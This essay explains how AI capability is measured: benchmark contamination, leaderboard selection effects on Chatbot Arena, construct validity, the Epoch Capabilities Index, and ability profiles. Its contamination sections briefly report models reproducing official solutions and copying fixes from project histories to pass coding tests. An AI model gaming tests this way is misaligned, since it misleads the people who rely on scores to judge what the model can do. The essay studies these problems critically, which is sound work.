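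To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reproduced parts of the official solution or the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the transcripts for hints. The results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. They give little reason to doubt the large gains that models made on the test before they neared its ceiling.

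The tests were also too easy to pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that wrote stricter tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, and these rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 solutions checked. The five leading agents lost 14.6 points on average. All of the top 30 changed rank, and the leader fell to fifth. Stricter tests can repeat the mistake of accepting only one particular solution, and *SWE-ABS* includes a step meant to prevent this. If the step works, the old ranking depended heavily on wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted.

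OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 as broken, and a panel of engineers confirmed 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* cites a separate audit of the whole set, in which the auditor judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

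The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones account for only about 70 points, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests that are too lenient, and a model could pass others only by guessing an unstated requirement or by having seen it before. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. When the firm switched to DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on its coding index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 16 points on DeepSWE when someone changed the tasks.

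### Choosing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, has no fixed answers to leak. A visitor types any request, gets replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley-Terry method, a statistical technique also used to rank players in sports and games. The method gives each model a strength, and the chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths.

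If model A wins two thirds of its votes against model B, and B wins two thirds against model C, the Arena's method rates A twice as strong as B and four times as strong as C. It therefore predicts A would beat C 80% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. The Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and reports them on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in strength. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. The method assumes one number per model is enough. If voters prefer A for programming and C for jokes, the ranking of A and C depends on how many people ask for each.

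Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that the Arena let companies test unreleased versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Arena scores often have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so if a company submitted 27 identical models, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

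LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that these two scores are within each other's margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can exploit chance differences by publishing the higher score. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation in which private testing raises the best score, but its text gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on a spread the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks as people vote on the released model. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

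New votes correct for luck but not for tuning. A company that tests 27 versions will find the one that Arena voters like best, and later votes will confirm that they like it. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena considers such testing a benefit because, in its view, a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that companies that can quietly withdraw weak results have an incentive to game the ranking, and that the public loses a useful signal about how good those companies are at building models.

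The disagreement is about whether Arena votes are the goal or only a stand-in for it. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes a likely example. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick jumped to second place on the Arena in April 2025, which puzzled users because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. Meta had apparently optimized the Arena version for conversation, and it differed from the version people could use.

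Singh and colleagues also trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but with different shares of it from the Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, but did little for other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI judge in place of voters. The experiment shows that a developer could improve its standing on Arena-like requests without improving much else, but not that any company did so. Companies have unequal opportunities to do this, since OpenAI's and Google's models took part in enough contests to receive an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all the Arena's data. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. Several of the researchers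 work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

### Construct validity

A test can be free of leaks and selective reporting and still not measure the ability it is said to measure. The degree to which it does is called its *construct validity*. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji and four co-authors, argues that a high score on a "general" benchmark can't establish general ability, because any dataset is a limited collection that particular people put together for particular reasons. The title alludes to a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world.

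Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and found 445 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts answered the same set of questions about each paper. About 22% of the papers did not define the ability they claimed to measure, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the test measured that ability, and only 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are rough because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

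A missing argument doesn't make a test invalid, but some of the review's examples show that a test's name can overstate what it measures. AIME is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so it uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but a doubtful test of "logical reasoning", which its makers also mention. The score's validity therefore depends on what the reader takes it to measure, and school mathematics is the safer interpretation.

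Researchers can also check validity with data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should agree with one another (*convergent validity*) and agree less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). Suppose scores on three mathematics tests correlate at 0.9 with one another, but also at 0.9 with scores on a history test. These correlations would not show that the three tests measure mathematics in particular rather than how good a model is overall.

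### Papers about outdated models

Academic researchers often test models that are already out of date and draw conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this lag in *Frontier Lag*. They collected 112,303 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models and used an AI model to pick out the 18,574 that evaluate one on a practical subject such as medicine, law or coding. For each paper, they compared the best model it tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI gives each model a single score (GPT-5 has 150 points).

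The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about 4 points a year. Of the papers whose full text the auditors could read, 82% did not say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. The lag exists on every assumption, but the median ranges from 3.83 points if the tests took place a year before publication to 14.84 if they took place on the day of publication. Among the 746 papers that do state a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points.

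About half of the abstracts in the audit draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. Of the papers on models with adjustable reasoning whose full text was available, only 21% report whether reasoning was switched on. In 995 of the 12,643 papers from 2025 and early 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, though most of these papers name only "ChatGPT", which the auditors usually counted as GPT-3.5. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any experiment with a newer model, so they can't say how many of the findings would change. A paper showing that GPT-4o mini makes certain diagnostic errors may be correct, but a doctor or regulator can be misled by reading it as evidence about the models of 2026.

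### Remedies

The most obvious remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* describes a program in which a score counts as verified only if it comes from the foundation's hidden puzzles and official process. A panel of academics audits that process. The foundation accepts donations from five AI companies whose models it may test. It says the money doesn't influence the results, and the panel gives outsiders some reason to believe that claim.

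A hidden test set repairs the fixed test without changing the tasks or the metric, so scores from different years remain comparable. But the set becomes less secret over time, because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company's computers. The foundation therefore calls some of its sets "semi-private". Secrecy also makes flaws harder to find. Engineers discovered the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks. If the tasks had been hidden, outsiders would have taken the 82 flawed ones for hard ones. An independent panel with access to the questions can solve part of this problem if it checks individual tasks as well as the procedure.

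Replacing the questions regularly keeps a test ahead of the training data without secrecy. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Zheng, Lin and colleagues presented coding tests generated by a program, arguing that updating tests by hand takes about two months and is too slow. Scores fell by 31.2% on average across their variants. Some of that fall may be due to harder questions, which partly supports the framework-relative view. As with the successive ARC tests, the old and new scores form one series only if the questions are equally difficult. That is reasonable to assume if the questions come from a stable source, such as a yearly exam, and testers can check it by giving old and new questions to the same people.

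Outside verification addresses a different problem, which is that each developer can choose its own settings and report its own best run. Singh and colleagues want similar rules for the Arena, with every score published, including those of private versions, and a public limit on how many versions a company may test at once. Such rules make scores comparable by fixing one framework for everyone, and a moderate defender of the framework-relative view would ask for no more than that. The scores stop being comparable if the verifier then mixes frameworks, as the ARC Prize results list appears to do with its two harnesses.

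Hiding questions, writing new ones and verifying scores do not improve construct validity, since a verified score on hidden puzzles still measures performance on puzzles. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors define the ability in advance and explain why the tasks represent it. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors to report details such as the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode and tools. The checklist comes closest to accepting the framework-relative view outright, because it treats a result without its settings as incomplete. Yet their own audit needed a common scale to show that papers trail the frontier. They repeated it with Arena scores and Artificial Analysis's index and found a lag on all three scales, although its size varied.

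## Statistical indices: many benchmarks combined into one number

Gringras and Salahshoor could measure how far academic papers trail the frontier only because Epoch AI had already placed about 200 models on one scale. That scale is an *index*, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. When one benchmark saturates, the makers of an index can add a harder one and continue the index, so it is the most practical form of the fixed-metric view.

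### Why one number can work

A single number can summarize many tests only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Psychologists noticed this pattern in people more than a century ago. Children who know many words also tend to be good at arithmetic and puzzles, and an IQ score summarizes that tendency.

AI models show the same pattern. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated one ability number for each of 179 models and checked how well it accounted for their scores on 38 benchmarks. They report R², the share of the variation in the scores that the number accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because the researchers estimated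 the abilities from the same scores.

They also tried a harder check against an outside measure, METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line from the combined ability score to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had tested, then predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. When they instead used each of the 18 benchmarks with enough data on its own, the median R² was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average.

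Scores on different benchmarks agree partly because models have improved over time. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged four to twelve because both grow with age. Similarly, the models in the data span several years, and newer ones generally had more computing power and better training, so nearly all their scores rose together. The correlation therefore tells us less about whether the best of this month's models at programming is also the best at reading maps. The exceptions suggest that it may not be, since Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

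### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where different students often sit different exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from one table of results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each model as a test-taker and each whole benchmark as a single question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

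score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

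If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, since σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. The two models are therefore 3 units apart. The formula uses the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which gains from 50% to 75% and from 75% to 90% were equal in an earlier example.

Benchmarks differ in slope as well as difficulty. Epoch gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same difficulty of 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. The formula predicts that a model at 140 points will score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 will score 59% and 72%. Raising a model's predicted score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes well between models near that difficulty but is of little use for others, while WeirdML distinguishes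 less sharply between models over a wider range.

The same formula can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. In this example both slopes are 1.

| Model | Score on test X | Score on test Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not taken |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | not taken | 73% |

P is level with X. Q is 2 units above X and 1 unit below Y, so Y is 3 units harder than X. R is 1 unit above Y, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so it is 4 units above both X and P. The formula also gives estimates for the empty cells, about 5% for P on Y and about 98% for R on X.

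The comparison between P and R depends entirely on Q. Suppose Q's developer had trained it on leaked questions from Y, and that Q would otherwise have scored 12%. Y would then actually be 4 units harder than X, and R would be 5 units above P. The leak makes Y look easier than it is, so R's score comes out one unit too low. Contamination in one model can distort the scores of others, and having many connecting models is the best protection.

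The real table is sparse. The original data contained 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the slopes are unknown and the scores conflict, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Epoch's current version produces a range of plausible values for each and publishes a 90% interval for every model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the ends of the curve provide little information about ability.

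### Weights from a formula and weights by choice

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index. It chooses the tests and their weights, then takes the weighted average of the scores. A reader who knows the weights can recompute the result, and a model's score stays the same when other companies release new models. A model's ECI score can change even when no one has tested it again, because Epoch estimates everything jointly.

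Someone must keep revising a chosen list of benchmarks, and each revision starts a new series of scores unless the firm that publishes the index recalculates the old ones. Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index in October 2026, and Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* that the new ratings made a lot more sense.

Item response theory weights the tests implicitly, through the slope of each test's curve. Near the middle of the curve, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. If the two tests are equally noisy, ARC-AGI has about seven times as much influence on the estimate for a model whose ability is near the difficulty of both tests, because influence grows with the square of the slope (0.21² ÷ 0.08² ≈ 6.9). This weighting makes sense if tests with steeper slopes are better measures of general ability, but a test can also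 have a steep slope because it covers something narrow.

People also choose which benchmarks to include. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. If the tests that meet these criteria are mostly about programming and mathematics, their common factor will mostly reflect those subjects too.

The two indices usually agree on large gaps but can disagree about the top models. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind, but Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that it matched Fable on the ECI. An investor asking which company is ahead gets a different answer from each index, though each result is correct by that index's rules.

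### Measuring the pace of progress

An index covers years of models, so people use it to judge whether AI progress is speeding up. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

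The earlier half of that comparison is less certain. GPT-4's score from March 2023 is 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. That 18-point range is nearly two thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model of late 2025, which scored 154.0. Fitting a line through many models reduces the problem, but the estimated speed-up still depends on the rate of progress in the earlier period, for which there is little good data.

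In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested the claim more carefully on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and compared how well the curves predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch declined to name a precise growth rate.

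WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that companies have not trained them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch adds that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. There is little evidence of faster progress outside those subjects, though the evidence within them is good.

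Anthropic runs its own version of the index, the AECI, which combines internal and external benchmarks. It can include models that outsiders have never seen, and its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's because the tests differ. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found that the trend in its best scores had steepened with that model. It estimated the speed-up at 1.86-fold or 4.28-fold, depending on where it split the trend into old and new parts.

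The range is so wide because the estimated rate depends heavily on when the new trend is assumed to have begun. By Anthropic's figures, its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview came out about 5.8 points above that line, roughly five months ahead of schedule. If the new trend began on the old line six months before the release, it must have risen by 13.6 + 5.8/0.5 = 25.2 points a year, or 1.85 times the old rate. If it began seven weeks before, the rate is about 57 points a year, or 4.2 times the old rate. Anthropic fitted its lines to several models, so this is not its calculation, but the same problem applies. We can tell from one unusually good model that a jump happened, but we can barely estimate how fast it was.

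The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, did not settle the matter. It scored about 1 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. But it scored below Mythos Preview, so it set no record and did not affect a trend fitted to record scores.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and reviewed internal data, including unreleased models' scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

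The main public number behind this estimate comes from the index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is a correction, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

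Including unreleased models changes the result. Anthropic's report on its model Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models not yet on sale, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and that the rate did not otherwise change.

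Infobae also lists METR's doubts about its own number. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. But the number could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, but the index can't support that figure because it doesn't measure why models improve.

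Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research and said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

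The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy ties certain precautions to the pace of AI-driven progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold requires a scale on which the size of the differences between models is meaningful, as well as their order.

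### Where the intervals come from

The ECI's intervals come largely from the curve that Epoch assumed. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, moving from 95% to 99% takes as much extra capability as moving from 50% to 84%, about 1.65 units. On a straight line, the second gain would take more than eight times as much capability as the first. The intervals between IQ scores also come from the scoring method. Test-makers traditionally rank people and then spread the ranks along a bell curve, which makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145.

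Data could in principle show which curve is right, but they barely distinguish the candidates. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit barely changed, with R² values of about 0.864 and 0.868.

The method assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and can only slide along the scale or stretch. Without that assumption, we could replace each capability value C with e^C, adjust every benchmark's curve to compensate, and predict exactly the same scores. Steady progress on the old scale would become exponential progress on the new one, and we could not use benchmark results to choose between the two scales, only to rank the models. Assuming a common shape is convenient, but nobody has a strong reason to think that going from 22% to 37% represents the same gain as going from 88% to 95% on a chess test,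 a law exam and a coding test alike.

The zero and the units are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only C − D matters, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore has to fix two points, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences between scores are meaningless because they depend on the choice of scale. GPT-5 scored 66% higher than GPT-4 in the original paper (2.65 against 1.60), but it scores 19% higher on the current scale (150 against 125.8). The relative sizes of the gaps hardly changed, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the relative sizes of temperature differences. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is about 80% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the old scale and 83% on the new one. The small difference comes from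 newer data and methods.

The effect of one ECI point varies from test to test. Five extra points multiply a model's odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Chess ratings are more consistent, because a 100-point lead implies the same odds against any opponent.

New benchmarks can distort the index in a different way, by weighting it toward whatever models are currently good at. Suppose models improve at a constant 1 unit a year in writing and 2 units a year in mathematics. If the easier tests cover both equally and the harder tests cover only mathematics, the index will rise by 1.5 units a year while models progress through the easier tests and by 2 units a year once they reach the harder ones. The index would show progress accelerating by a third, although neither ability had sped up.

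Something like this may have happened in 2024, when reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit them. In the ECI, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, as we would expect if the scale had shifted toward what the new models do best. But the steeper slopes could have other causes. Older tests have fewer scores from models near their level, and scores close to the floor or ceiling give flatter slopes. The formula may also have accounted for the change correctly. The coincidence is a good reason to doubt the size of the 2024 acceleration, but only a weak reason to doubt that it happened.

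The agreement between METR's time horizons and the ECI is less independent than it appears. The time horizons rest on nearly the same statistical curve, and they also moved to harder, multi-step tasks as models improved.

Even so, the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with plain rank order, so numbering the models from worst to best would produce much the same chart. This suggests that no reasonable alternative curve is likely to change the broad picture. It is weaker evidence that the distances between models are right, because any set of scores that is spread fairly evenly will correlate strongly with its own ranks. Ranks are also a poor measure of the speed of progress, since a company that released a hundred tiny upgrades would climb a hundred places, while a rival that released the same total improvement at once would climb one. Epoch addressed a related problem in its April study by filling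 in the days between releases, so that frequent launches would not look like faster progress, and still found the acceleration.

Epoch calls the single number "over-simplified", says that a score means nothing in isolation, and warns that companies can optimize for the benchmarks. It claims only that, in theory, a jump of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that a change in the slope of the trend means a change in the speed of progress. It does not claim that equal gains on the index mean equal gains on other measures. When the index launched, for instance, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

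We can check "equally impressive" against people's impressions, and in at least one case they disagreed with the scale. The original paper put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at perhaps double the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many users felt the opposite. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data on older models make those estimates unreliable. Either may be true, but if we explain away impressions whenever they disagree with the scale, we can't also use them as evidence that the scale is right.

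In Epoch's simulations, the method reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months, so it could give an early warning. The researchers knew that ability had accelerated in the simulated data, but with real models it is still unclear whether a change in the trend comes from the models or the tests.

Some uses of an index avoid most of these objections. Epoch also estimates that the computing power developers need to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This estimate compares models at the same level, as Roodman and Bye did with prices, so it depends much less on how far apart the levels are. A claim that progress has accelerated depends entirely on those distances. A doubling of Anthropic's pace on an index of well-specified tasks is therefore best read as a finding about those tasks, and as a strong hint about general ability rather than a measurement of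 it.

### Gaps that widen on one metric and shrink on another

The choice of scale also affects comparisons between developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a small developer whose budget stays fixed to a leading one whose spending on computing power grows exponentially. The small developer improves more slowly, but it still improves because chips get cheaper and training methods get better for everyone.

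They prove that if a metric has an upper limit and never falls as computing power rises, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, because both approach the same limit. If a metric has no limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when the metric grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. This double logarithm grows very slowly. Increasing computing power 10,000-fold, from 10^24 to 10^28 operations, raises it only from 4.01 to 4.17.

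One pair of models can show both patterns. Suppose a task consists of separate steps, and a model has the same small chance of failing each one. At first the leading model fails 1% of steps and the cheap one 2%. Later the rates are 0.1% and 0.4%, so the leader's failure rate has fallen tenfold and the cheap model's fivefold.

| | Leading model | Cheap model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task, early | 90% | 82% | 9 points |
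| Success on a 10-step task, later | 99% | 96% | 3 points |
| Longest task with 50% success, early | 69 steps | 34 steps | 35 steps |
| Longest task with 50% success, later | 693 steps | 173 steps | 520 steps |

The cheap model is catching up on the 10-step task but falling further behind on task length. Fogelson and colleagues found the same contrast when they plotted METR's time-horizon trend both ways. Both descriptions are correct. An engineer who hands out short tasks and checks each one will soon find the cheap model good enough, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep paying for the leading model.

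Like task length, indices have no upper limit. In the data behind the ECI, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. If that continues, the gap between the two developers in ECI points will keep growing even as the gap on every benchmark inside the index disappears. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so the share of games won against humans no longer distinguishes it from a supercomputer, but chess ratings still can.

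Fogelson and colleagues apply this to the competition between the United States and China, where one metric might show the gap growing while a similar one shows it shrinking. Export controls on chips could preserve a lead in abilities whose value rises without limit. For abilities that are useful or dangerous once they are good enough, such as guiding a novice through a hazardous procedure, the controls would only delay the country that is behind. The proof is about the long run and assumes that progress in chips and methods spreads to everyone, so even on a metric with a ceiling, the leader may pull further ahead for years before the gap begins to close.

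## Ability profiles: several scores instead of one

In an earlier example, model A was better at programming and model B was better at translation, so which one led overall depended on the weight given to each ability. An *ability profile* reports a separate score for each ability, so it doesn't require weights.

In the theory that Perrier applies to AI, a measurement assigns numbers to things so that the numbers preserve some relation among them. Here the relation is "at least as capable as". A single scale can represent it only if the relation is complete (it covers every pair of models) and transitive (if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C).

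Both conditions can fail. If "at least as capable" means doing at least as well on every test, neither A nor B in the example is at least as capable as the other. If it means winning at least as many tests, the comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose X scores 90, 70 and 50 on three tests, Y scores 70, 50 and 90, and Z scores 50, 90 and 70. X beats Y on two tests, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so no scale can represent these comparisons. A weighted average always gives an order, but the order depends partly on the weights. Perrier suggests that capability may need a partial ordering, in which some pairs of models have no ranking. A profile provides one by ranking a model above another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on some. The higher-ranked model is then ahead under any positive weights.

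### Rating the questions

The ADeLe method (short for "annotated demand levels"), described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, builds ability profiles from ordinary benchmark questions.

The first step is to rate every question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands. Eleven of these are thinking skills, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are *volume* and *atypicality*. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need, so ten easy sums in one question count as a long task, not as advanced mathematics. Atypicality reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, which helps to separate skill from recall. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

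The researchers wrote a description and three examples for each level, and GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a common set of ratings, which correlated at 0.86 on average with GPT-4o's. People and a language model can therefore apply the scales in much the same way, though they could agree and still be wrong about what makes a question hard for a machine.

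The second step is to estimate a model's level on each ability. For knowledge of natural science, the researchers keep only the questions that demand at least as much science knowledge as any other ability. They find the share the model gets right at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts success half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, that level is 4.3. The model answered 62% of these questions correctly, but that percentage depends on how many questions there are at each level. If someone repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, it would fall below 40%. The estimate of 4.3 would stay the same because the success rate at each level would not change.

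Unlike an ECI score, the estimate also doesn't change when other companies' models are added. But a level-4 science question may also require level-4 logic, so a model with excellent knowledge and poor logic will get too low a score for knowledge. The ratings also stop at "5 or more", so the researchers add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half the weight in the fit. Scores above 5 therefore depend heavily on that assumption.

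### Predicting success on new questions

The third step is to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. In practice, the researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using the 19 ratings of each question and the model's record of right and wrong answers.

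Each predictor's score is its AUROC, the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random question the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The averages in the table give more weight to the stronger models.

| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
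| Demand ratings, average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Demand ratings, GPT-4o only | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Demand ratings, OpenAI o1 only | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Language model trained on the questions' text, average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratings have no advantage on familiar tasks, but they predict better on unfamiliar ones, which is good evidence that they capture something that different benchmarks share. The predicted probabilities were also more accurate, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the predictor trained on text.

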